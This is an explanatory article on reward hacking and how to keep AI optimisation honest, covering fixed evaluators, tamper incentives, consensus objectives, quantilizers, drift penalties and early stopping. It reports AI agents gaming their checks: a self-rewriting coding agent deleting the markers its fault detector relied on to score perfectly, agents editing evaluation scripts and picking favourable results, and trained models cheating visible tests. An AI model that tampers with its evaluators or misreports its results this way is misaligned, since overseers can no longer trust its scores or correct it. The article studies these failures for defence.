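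In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a larger study with stricter checks. Teams of five Claude agents looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each behaviour, the agents optimised a combined score from three to five public benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so a method got zero unless it improved every benchmark. The researchers kept back an additional benchmark, which the agents' instructions never mentioned.

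For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest combined score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. They tested their choices with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate experiment, agents that optimised only one benchmark found methods that didn't generalise.

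Some checks were more independent than others. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection used a different kind of task, while the one for power seeking used new games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised for. Petri used a Claude model as both auditor and judge, and that model may share blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods.

The researchers also checked whether the training had damaged the models' general abilities, but this check could detect only large losses. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on an ability test lay entirely below the original model's. On a 200-item test of following instructions, a method could pass despite a drop of about 11 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the allowed margin, but all ten scores are unlikely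 to have fallen by chance.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of those 39, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues point out that even without cheating, the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is too high on average.

### When nobody can measure the goal

People set the target in all of these studies. They wrote SpecBench's tests, chose the tasks AIDE² used to compare agents, and decided which benchmarks Anthropic's agents would optimise. Researchers need a second measurement to show that a score has failed, so they tend to study problems that have one. Anthropic chose the problem in its April study because it has a single objective measure of success, and says that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

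None of the studies tested how well held-out checks catch faults in objectives that AI systems write for themselves, so the evidence about such objectives is indirect.

For some goals, there is nothing to hold out. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare kinds of misbehaviour may have no benchmark, which leaves automated researchers with nothing to optimise. Similarly, no hidden answer key can exist today for choosing research that will prove important in twenty years.

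People can still measure part of such a goal. If a proposed experiment gives different results when repeated, that is a good reason to reject it, but reliable results don't make the research important. A partial check can therefore rule out bad candidates without showing that the rest are good. Anthropic makes a similar point about its August study, noting that Petri is only a proxy for real-world misbehaviour and that the accepted methods may have harmed abilities nobody measured.

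An AI system could also write the check, but the check might then leave out the same things as the objective, and hiding it from the search would not fix that. The help-desk agent left solved problems out of its formula, and it might not ask about them on the phone either.

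## Fixed evaluators and objectives that change during the search

The company would learn from the phone calls how well its replies had worked, but only after the agent had sent them. To prevent trouble earlier, the company could fix the score before the agent starts. This could mean using a *frozen objective*, whose formula stays the same throughout the search, or a *fixed evaluator*, which the optimising system can neither rewrite nor influence while the search runs.

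The agent never changed the help-desk formula after writing it, so the formula was frozen. The evaluator still wasn't fixed, because the agent could bring the complaints count to zero by dropping a link. An evaluator can also be fixed without a frozen formula, for example if a manager revises the formula every Monday but gives the agent no access to the formula or the records it uses.

Freezing the formula keeps scores from different weeks comparable, and keeping the evaluator fixed stops the agent from corrupting the measurement, but the formula can still be wrong.

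### Removing the reason to tamper

The obvious way to keep an evaluator fixed is to prevent the system it scores from changing it. Users of AlphaEvolve, for example, run the evaluator themselves, and AlphaEvolve only proposes programs and receives their scores. But Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to prevent tampering indefinitely as agents become more capable. They look instead for designs in which an agent gains nothing by tampering.

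Their main example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step the agent receives

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the reward for each diamond in the goal area, d, should be 1 and the reward for each rock, r, should be −1. The agent starts with a faulty formula that rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the formula, while two other squares flip d or r between −1 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that plans perfectly will set both to 1 and collect diamonds and rocks alike. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the intended formula would give it 0.

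One remedy is to have the agent judge every possible future by its current formula, not the one it would have by then, so that changing the formula gains it nothing. A help-desk agent built this way would have no reason to delete the complaints term from its formula, because it would still count complaints when comparing plans.

However, the same agent would have a reason to stop a manager from correcting a bad formula, because its work under the new formula would score worse by the old one. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a variant that plans as if its formula will never change. It neither seeks corrections nor resists them, so it passes the user on its way, receives the right formula and collects diamonds.

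Another approach treats people's feedback as evidence about what they want. The agent then gains only by making the evidence more informative. The approach depends heavily on correct assumptions about how feedback reflects people's wishes, and an agent might press people too hard for answers.

Even if the formula is protected, the help-desk agent could still distort its inputs by removing the complaint link. Everitt and colleagues suggest addressing this problem by computing the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. If the agent knows that customers are still unhappy, an empty complaints log does not raise its reward. However, the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, which is itself a hard problem.

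These results show that an agent has no incentive to tamper under stated assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show how to specify a good reward function. An agent with no incentive to tamper would still send stock replies if the help-desk formula rewarded them.

### A perfect score for hiding the fault

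*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps the working versions in an archive, from which it chooses the parents of later versions. Across 80 rewrites, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to correct a fault in the underlying language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text. For example, it might write that all the tests had passed when it had not run any.

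To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent worked on three tasks and could score up to 2.

The system made 150 rewrites. One version legitimately scored 1.67, and its lineage included attempted fixes such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0. Despite an instruction not to change the markers the detector relied on, it had removed them, which hid the fault from the detector without fixing it.

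The researchers had frozen the scoring function and hidden it from the agent. (Such hacking was more frequent when they did not hide it.) But the evaluator was not fixed, because it relied on markers produced by code the agent could edit. Hiding a score, as Srikanth and colleagues did with AIDE²'s private score, is therefore not enough to fix an evaluator. If software outside the agent had kept the log, the agent could not have removed the markers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers suggest exploring designs in which one part of the system is closed to modification by the agent and can evaluate and halt the rest.

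This was one run on a narrow problem, so it is weak evidence of how often agents tamper. But it shows that a search can arrive at tampering quickly, since reaching the perfect score took only two rewrites starting from the original agent.

### Turning a judge into a formula

A judge model is also frozen if neither the model nor its rubric changes, but it may still score the same answer differently on different occasions. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to "distill it into a fixed function first".

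The method for turning an expert's choices into a score would work with a judge's choices too. The company could show the judge many pairs of replies and record which it prefers. It would describe each reply by a few numbers, such as its length, whether it names the customer's product and whether it suggests a next step. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best fit

P(judge prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))),

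where s is the weighted sum of a reply's numbers. The search maximises s and never consults the judge.

The formula is fast, it gives a reply the same score every time, and people can test it before the search begins. Fitting it to many verdicts also averages out the judge's random errors. If half of the error variance in the best-of-1,000 example were random and half systematic, removing the random half would raise the winner's expected goal value from 2.29 to 2.65.

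The judge's systematic errors survive distillation into a simple formula s, and the formula adds new errors by ignoring anything its inputs don't measure. If the judge scores longer replies slightly higher, s will reward length without limit, and the search can produce replies far longer than any the judge evaluated. Distillation therefore makes a judge more consistent and easier to inspect, but not necessarily harder to exploit.

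Google Cloud also recommends making correctness a pass/fail requirement instead of one term in a summed score, so that a wrong candidate fails however fast it is. It calls this the primary defence against gaming. The requirement depends on good tests, and the tests for Ju's program missed the rounding error. Google Cloud also suggests guiding the search with a measurement that needs few resources and confirming the winners with one that needs more, which would help catch such errors.

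### Why a frozen objective may need to change

If a formula fails to measure something at the start, freezing it preserves that flaw throughout the search. The flaw may not show in the scores. In Lo and Zhao's model, agents with a wrong target improve by the evaluator's measure at exactly the same rate as agents with the right one.

The case for changing an objective is strongest when new information arrives from outside. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with small language models and a larger reward model that stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected fresh judgements of the latest model's answers, trained a new proxy reward model on them and optimised the language model against it. They repeated nearly every version with eight random seeds.

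Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round, because the new judgements covered the kinds of answers the search had begun to produce. For most versions, the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new proxy on the judgements from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest judgements or a sample. Correcting the objective does not necessarily undo what a model learned from the faulty one. Models that continued from the previous round's model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, and restarting from the original model was more robust.

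These proxies improved because the stand-in judge supplied information that the old proxies lacked. An AI system that revises its own objective may have no source of such information.

### Forty-two objectives and one vote

Zhang and colleagues, physicists at the University of California San Diego, used agents to design solvers for logic problems. They tried to reduce blind spots without collecting new human judgements by having the agents write many objectives and combine them in a vote.

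The logic problems are 3-SAT problems, in which the solver must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause on a list holds. A clause gives required values for three variables and holds if at least one of them has its required value, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The test problems had 4.3 clauses per variable, so one with 2,560 variables had about 11,000 clauses. They were *planted*, meaning that the generator chose a solution first and built the clauses around it.

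The solvers simulate a physical system in which each variable moves gradually between false and true, and clauses that stay unsatisfied exert more and more pressure. Their efficiency is measured by the number of simulation steps they take. People wanted a solver that was efficient on large problems, but testing on large problems takes a lot of computation, and a solver that looks fast with 100 variables may be far too slow with more than 1,000.

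Four agents, all running on GPT-5.2, shared the work:

- The *planner* studied earlier designs and proposed directions for new ones.
- The *designer* wrote the code for each new solver and analysed its results.
- The *objective agent* wrote new scoring functions.
- The *meta-agent* reviewed the scoring functions after every 20 proposals, raised or lowered their weights and advised the objective agent on what to write next.

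In the main campaign, a person wrote one of the 42 objectives and the objective agent wrote the rest. Every objective ranked every design, and an objective counted for more if its ranking agreed with the others. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings:

τ = (pairs of designs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (all pairs).

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Each objective's weight is proportional to

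max(median τ with the other objectives, 0) × 0.9^age,

where age is the number of rounds since the objective agent wrote it. An objective ten rounds old keeps about 35% of its original weight.

Suppose three objectives of the same age each rank three solvers, with 0 as the best rank. Solver A has a smooth record but only on small problems, B has solved the largest problems, and C has solved medium ones.

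| Objective | A | B | C | Median τ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest size solved | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Size solved, then speed | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Forecast from small problems | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1/3 | 0 |
| **Weighted average rank** | **2** | **0** | **1** | | |

The two size-based objectives rank A, B and C identically, so their τ is 1. The forecast also ranks B above C but reverses the other two pairs, so its τ with each size-based objective is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −1/3. Each objective has two τ values, and their median is the midpoint, which is 1/3 for each size-based objective and −1/3 for the forecast. The forecast is therefore excluded from the vote, which ranks B first and A last. If all three objectives had equal weight, A and C would have tied.

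Something similar happened to design 247. The expert's objective fitted a power law and an exponential to a solver's step counts, then made a forecast for 2,000 variables that relied mostly on whichever curve fitted better. Design 247 had been tested only up to 320 variables, where its results followed a power law almost perfectly. The expert's objective ranked it second, and ranked design 340, which had solved problems with 1,810 variables, sixth. The consensus put design 340 first and design 247 in 172nd place.

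The low rank does not prove that design 247 was bad, since nobody had tested it on large problems. If the search had used only the expert's objective, the design's high rank would probably have led to those tests, because the software tried only the better-ranked designs on larger problems. Such a search may therefore correct some of its own bad forecasts, but it needs the extra tests to do so.

### What the comparison found

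On problems with 2,560 variables generated after the search, design 340 needed a median of about 655,000 steps. The original solver, even after tuning, had not solved half of them in 25 million steps. The system clearly worked, but this comparison does not show how much the changing objectives contributed.

Zhang and colleagues started every search from the solver that reached 453 and compared the arrangements by the largest size solved. The table gives the results at the end of each run instead of after 56 new designs.

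| Objective | Largest size solved | New designs |
|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | 1,280 | 166 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 905 | 166 |
| Expert's objective, frozen, run 1 | 2,560 | 166 |
| Expert's objective, frozen, run 2 | 640 | 166 |
| AI-written objective, frozen | 905 | 62 |
| Share of problems solved at 320 variables, frozen | 453 | 62 |
| Average of log step counts, frozen, two runs | 453 and 453 | 62 and 57 |

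The best result came from a frozen objective. The first expert run reached the largest size in the test schedule and produced the fastest solver at that size. At 1,810 variables, that solver needed a median of 68,000 steps, compared with 125,000 for design 340.

But the second expert run used the same settings and ended at 640. Each size in the schedule is about 1.4 times the one before, so the two expert runs finished four sizes apart, with the full consensus halfway between them. Removing the meta-agent lowered the result by one size, which is far less than the gap between those two runs of the same method, so the experiment can't show that the meta-agent helped.

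The comparison also cannot show whether the consensus method is better than the expert method. If the two were equally good, a single consensus run would still beat both expert runs by luck about one time in three. With three runs of each, every consensus run would have to beat every expert run for the chance of getting that result by luck to be as low as one in 20. The runs also used different amounts of computation, because different objectives led to different designs being chosen for the compute-intensive tests.

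These few runs show that a good frozen objective can do very well or badly, that a search with a changing set of objectives can make real progress, and that a poor frozen objective can stop a search entirely. The starting solver had already mastered problems with 320 variables, so an objective that counted only successes at that size gave the search nothing to improve. Zhang and colleagues chose poor objectives like this one for their known faults, so the runs don't show how often people or AI systems would write one.

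The main argument for a consensus is that the outcome should depend less on one formula's blind spots. Testing that requires repeating the consensus run to see whether the results vary less. The main campaign, which reached 1,810, is not a proper repeat because it combined designs from several separate searches. Zhang and colleagues report that the consensus ranking is stable, since nine of the top ten designs stayed in the top ten after the meta-agent's adjustments. But this shows stability only within one archive of designs, and another run might produce quite different ones.

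### When the majority shares a mistake

Suppose the objective agent in the vote among three objectives replaces "Size solved, then speed" with another forecast from small problems. Both forecasts now favour solver A and outvote the remaining size-based objective, so solver A wins even though nobody has learned anything new about the solvers.

Zhang and colleagues recognise this weakness. In their archive, a group of 23 objectives linked by correlations of at least 0.7 made up 55% of the objectives but held 74% of the weight. For each member, 22 of the other 41 objectives were in the same group, so its median agreement would usually be high regardless of the remaining 19. The meta-agent was supposed to catch such problems by comparing the objectives with the research goal, but after its review the group held 90% of the weight.

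The group's weight may have been justified. The meta-agent favoured objectives that rewarded success on large problems, which was what people had asked for. But the meta-agent ran on the same model as the objective agent, so its approval is only weak evidence that the objectives were good. Some of the AI-written objectives had a mistake in common. They penalised solvers for the proportion of problems left unsolved, but the software stopped each successful test as soon as the solver had finished more than half. The recorded proportion was therefore usually 49%, however good the solver was.

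Judges from different companies also share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.39). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

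*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges give a reply 8, 8 and 9 out of 10. The reply might be worth 8, with errors of 0, 0 and 1, or it might be worth 2, with errors of 6, 6 and 7. The scores and the disagreement between the judges are the same in both cases. A search can exploit such shared errors. In one case, training against a panel of three judges produced wrong answers that a fourth judge also accepted.

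Telling the cases apart requires a measurement from outside the panel. One stronger judge is not enough, because its errors would look like errors shared by the panel. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measurements with independent errors can tell them apart. They suggest combining different kinds of measurement, such as an exact verifier and a judge that is not on the panel.

### The part that stayed fixed

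The objectives in the 3-SAT work changed, but people had fixed the tests by deciding which problem sizes to use, how many steps to allow and when a size counted as solved. The objective agent could write any function of the results, but it could not change the experiments that produced them. SAGA's agents have more freedom because they can also write the code that predicts a candidate's properties.

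Zhang and colleagues restricted their agents after preliminary experiments with fewer limits, in which the goal drifted and agents altered the evaluation scripts and picked out favourable results. The researchers do not report how often this happened. These problems are a good reason to let a system revise how it interprets measurements without letting it control the measurements themselves.

Fixed tests also miss some weaknesses, and changing the objectives doesn't necessarily reveal them. The research goal was to solve large, hard 3-SAT problems in general, but the test schedule used only planted ones. When Zhang and colleagues later tried problems without planted solutions, at nearly the same number of clauses per variable, design 340 could solve no larger problems than the original solver. On 52 problems at the largest size both could solve, design 340 needed a median of about 124,000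 steps, compared with 71,000 for the tuned original. All 42 objectives used results from planted problems, so no vote among them could have revealed this weakness.

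## Conservative objectives

Every formula in the logic-solver search missed the same weakness, so neither fixing the evaluator nor holding a vote could have exposed it. The company has the same problem if it can't tell what its help-desk formula leaves out. It can still limit the damage by having the agent optimise less, or choose only among replies for which the formula is probably reliable. A *conservative objective* gives up some score to do this. Each version requires a judgement about where the score can be trusted, so it matters whether people or the AI make that judgement.

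### Quantilizers

Suppose the agent drafts a thousand replies by imitating the company's staff, ranks them by score and sends one picked at random from the top ten. This is roughly a *quantilizer*, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantilizer has a base distribution D, such as the replies staff would write, and picks at random from the top fraction q of D as ranked by the score. It therefore chooses any action a with a probability of at most

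D(a) ÷ q.

If costs are never negative, the expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of an action drawn at random from D. For example, suppose one in 10,000 replies drawn from D would be ruinous and q is 0.01. In the worst case, all the ruinous replies are in the top 1%, so the risk of choosing one is at most 1 in 100.

This limit holds however bad the score is. Even if someone who wanted to ruin the company had written the formula, the risk would be at most 1%. This makes the limit useful for AI-written objectives, because nobody has to find the fault in the formula first.

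Best-of-n selection from the same base has a similar limit, since picking the best of 100 replies makes any one reply at most 100 times as likely. The quantilizer achieves a slightly higher average score under the same limit. With normally distributed scores, it averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean at q = 0.01, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any reply can become, but this limit weakens quickly when a search builds on its own results. If a second round starts from the replies kept in the first and again keeps the top 1%, a reply can become 10,000 times as likely, and a one-in-10,000 danger can become a certainty. Risk also builds up over repeated choices. An agent that takes a separate 1% risk of ruin 100 times has a 63% chance of ruin. The limit doesn't prevent common faults either. If staff send stock replies one time in 20,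 a quantilizer with q = 0.05 could send only stock replies.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on how the score errs. If the score can only overrate actions, no method has a better guarantee than quantilization. If it can also underrate them by any amount, only plain imitation of the base has any guarantee. Suppose half of the staff's replies are worth 10 points more than their scores and the other half are worth 10 points less. The scores are right on average, but the top half may consist entirely of overrated replies. The help-desk formula could easily underrate good replies, because a long reply that solves a hard problem does badly on tickets per hour.

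Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxies. In one, the goal was for a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught the robot to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, quantilizing with q = 0.01 gave much better results for the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. There were 380 recorded games, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have had about four to learn from.

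The AI may also supply the base distribution, in which case the guarantee depends on how much people know about that distribution. A language model trained to imitate the staff could be a reasonable base, because people can sample its replies and check them. If they find nothing ruinous in 30,000 replies, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. This check takes a lot of reading, and it works only if the readers can recognise a ruinous reply. An agent that has already trained on its own score is a poor base, because its replies may be mostly stock replies before any selection starts. A limit of 100 times their base rate would then not restrict them.

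### Penalties for drift

Developers of language models usually penalise drift instead of imposing a cut-off. They train a policy π to maximise

(average score under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training, and β is the price of moving away from it. The best policy under this objective gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(score(y)/β) ÷ Z,

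where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is known as an exponential tilt, and it has no ceiling like the quantilizer's 1/q. Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit scores 20 points more than everything else. With β = 2, the tilted policy uses it 2% of the time. With β = 1, it uses it 99.8% of the time.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*) prove that a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model can fail completely when scores have heavy tails. A policy can copy the reference model nearly always and, very rarely, give an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the chance that a reference answer scores above x is x^−2.5, so that one answer in 10¹⁵ scores above a million. A policy that raises this rate to one in 100,000 adds about 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.0002. If scores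 were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 50. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy gets a much higher average score with hardly any penalty, but 99,999 in every 100,000 of its answers are no better than before.

If the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, loosening the penalty keeps raising the true value. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for extreme answers, and using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce other policies.

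These measurements are less reassuring for a formula than for a learned reward model, because a formula can contain a division. If the agent had scored itself by tickets closed ÷ complaints, the score would have risen sharply as complaints approached zero. Capping each answer's score prevents this, although a capped score can still hide a very bad outcome.

### Drift in what happens

A policy can also stay close to the reference in each choice and still end up somewhere very different. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change, but over many doses the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, who wrote the paper, therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies reach each situation and what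 they do there. They prove that

(gain in true reward ÷ σ) ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy ÷ σ′) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under that policy. The χ² divergence measures drift and penalises large departures much more heavily than KL does. Suppose the proxy has risen by one standard deviation and χ² is 4. If r is 0.9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.14 standard deviations, but if r is 0.8, the right-hand side is negative and the formula does not guarantee any increase.

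People can use this result by measuring the true goal on ordinary behaviour alone. A manager could check a few hundred old tickets, work out how well the agent's formula correlates with solved problems, and get a guarantee that covers strategies nobody has thought of, regardless of who wrote the formula. But the correlation has to be high, and the guarantee fails if the agent does anything that the base policy never does.

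The paper's experiments used hand-written proxies and one learned reward model. Higher numbers are better, and each row has its own scale.

| True reward | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
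| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the "proxy alone" column. The χ² penalty also achieved most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but little of it in the pandemic. These results use the best strength for each penalty, which can be found only by measuring the true reward. A company that had to guess the strength would probably do worse, although the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

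### Tests on language models

*From Curiosity to Caution* penalises unusual answers one at a time. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer indicates how unusual that answer is. Best-of-n selection then uses

score − λ × prediction error.

With 512 answers to choose from, combining the reward model's score with a measure of how typical each answer was raised accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 81.1%. Picking the most typical answer without the reward model gave 80.3%, so the reward model added less than a percentage point. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the most typical answer was right 22.1% of the time, the combined method's choice 11.0% and the answer the reward model scored highest 1.7%. It is better to ignore a score that is bad enough, but people need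 problems with known answers to find out that it is.

Ordinary drift penalties help less against some exploits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks where it could cheat on visible tests. The model gamed 4% of the tasks before reinforcement learning and 57% afterwards. A KL penalty reduced the rate to 44%, and averaging several reward models reduced it to 41%. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the KL penalty lowered helpfulness by 9 points.

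One method trains a model to find exploits in the reward model and a second model to recognise them, then lowers the reward for suspicious answers. It reduced test gaming to 18%. This is more selective than penalising every unusual answer, but the second model can only learn to recognise exploits that the first one finds.

Another approach restricts the training updates. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the parameters change direction much more in runs that end in reward hacking than in clean ones. Keeping the updates within directions taken from a clean reference delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematics, but this method requires knowing beforehand that the reference is clean.

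### Taking the lowest of several scores

A search can also use several scorers and judge each answer by its lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this *worst-case optimisation*, along with a milder version that subtracts a multiple of the scorers' variance from their average. Suppose an answer worth 2 gets scores of 9, 8 and 2. The average of 6.3 might be enough for the answer to win, but the lowest score is correct. The method works as long as at least one scorer does not overrate the answer. If the third scorer makes the same mistake as the others and gives it 8, the lowest score is 8 and the answer is still overrated.

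Reward models often make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members had similar error patterns. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in their final training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computing resources an ensemble needs by giving each scorer its own final layer on top of one shared network and taking the lowest score. A likely drawback is that a fault in the shared network can affect every score.

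Zhou's panel was also a worst-case ensemble, because it accepted an answer only when all three judge models did. It accepted far more wrong answers once it was used as the training reward.

Worst-case scoring also rejects good answers. If each of ten scorers independently underrates 5% of them, the ensemble underrates about 40%. Rejecting those answers may be worthwhile if it prevents a disaster, but not if all the scorers miss that disaster anyway.

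The help-desk agent could write ten formulas and maximise the lowest score. Unlike in a consensus vote, high scores on the other formulas couldn't make up for a low score on one. The formulas would need a common scale, because otherwise the one with the smallest numbers would nearly always determine the result. If none of the ten counted solved problems, maximising the lowest score wouldn't stop the agent from solving fewer.

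### Stopping early

When optimising a score first improves performance on the true goal and then worsens it, the simplest remedy is to stop optimising near the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the decline geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction in that space.

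A walker who wants to get as far north-east as possible, but whose compass points due east, at first gains 0.71 metres towards the north-east for every metre walked. The walker then reaches a fence that runs south-south-east and follows it, because each metre along it still leads 0.38 metres further east. But each metre now also loses 0.38 metres of progress to the north-east. Training does much the same when it reaches the limits of what policies can do and keeps pushing in the proxy's direction.

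The remedy needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop once

(gain in proxy ÷ distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward).

For the walker, θ is 45° and sin θ is 0.71. The gain along the fence is 0.38, so under the rule the walker stops there. If θ is an upper bound, stopping there guarantees that the true reward has never fallen along the way.

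Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss given that most runs would not have gone wrong without the rule, so it makes most sense where a failure would be serious.

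The rule gives no protection if θ is too small, and an AI that left something out of its formula would probably also underestimate how far the formula is from the goal. A small held-out check can replace the angle, as it did for training on majority votes. But early stopping only helps if performance improves first, and in the legal-reasoning run, correct answers were already falling between the first checkpoints. Wang and colleagues point out that reducing optimisation pressure does not repair an unreliable reward, and recommend reshaping the reward as well as limiting policy drift.

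### Penalties on side effects

The methods so far stay close to known behaviour. A side-effect penalty allows new behaviour but discourages large changes to the world. *Correlated Proxies* lists this among the alternatives to its own approach, citing work by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2020. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of n auxiliary goals and scores an action a in situation s by

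score(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could still pursue auxiliary goal i afterwards. In early tests on small grid worlds with hand-written rewards, the agent learned, for example, to avoid pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck for good.

At the help desk, such a penalty could discourage the agent from deleting the complaints archive, which would permanently change what the agent could do. It would do less to discourage removing the complaint link, which the agent could restore at any time, or sending stock replies, which barely change its options. The penalty therefore works better against drastic, irreversible actions than against steady neglect. If the AI also chooses the auxiliary goals, it may leave out the one that a harmful action would affect.

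### Reading a reward as evidence

Inverse reward design is conservative in another way, because it doesn't take the written reward at face value. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assumed in 2017 that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the settings the designer has in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in those settings).

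Bayes' rule then gives a range of possible true rewards. In the paper's example, a designer who has only seen maps of grass and dirt writes a reward that doesn't mention lava. On those maps, a reward that forbids lava and one that permits it lead to the same behaviour, so the robot can't infer from the written reward which is right. A robot that plans for the worst of the plausible rewards will go around the lava.

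The assumption is reasonable for someone who knows what they want and has watched the robot behave well. An AI designer has neither advantage if it writes a formula from one sentence and never shows anyone the results. Its formula is evidence of how the AI understood the sentence, and the sentence is the only part that came from the company. For the same AI, the formula can't add anything. If the AI produced it from the goal G and its own general knowledge, then

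P(true goal | G, formula) = P(true goal | G),

when both sides also take that general knowledge into account. The AI would learn about as much by interviewing itself.

The method still applies if it treats people's words and choices as the evidence. The person who asked an agent to "make the help desk better" was presumably thinking of ordinary weeks, not one in which every customer gets a link to the manual. An agent that took this into account would be unsure how to value such a week and might ask. Human selection provides better evidence. When people watch several robots and reject the one that drags its legs, their choice depends on the true goal in the way inverse reward design assumes, even though an AI wrote all the rewards.

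### When a search has to be limited

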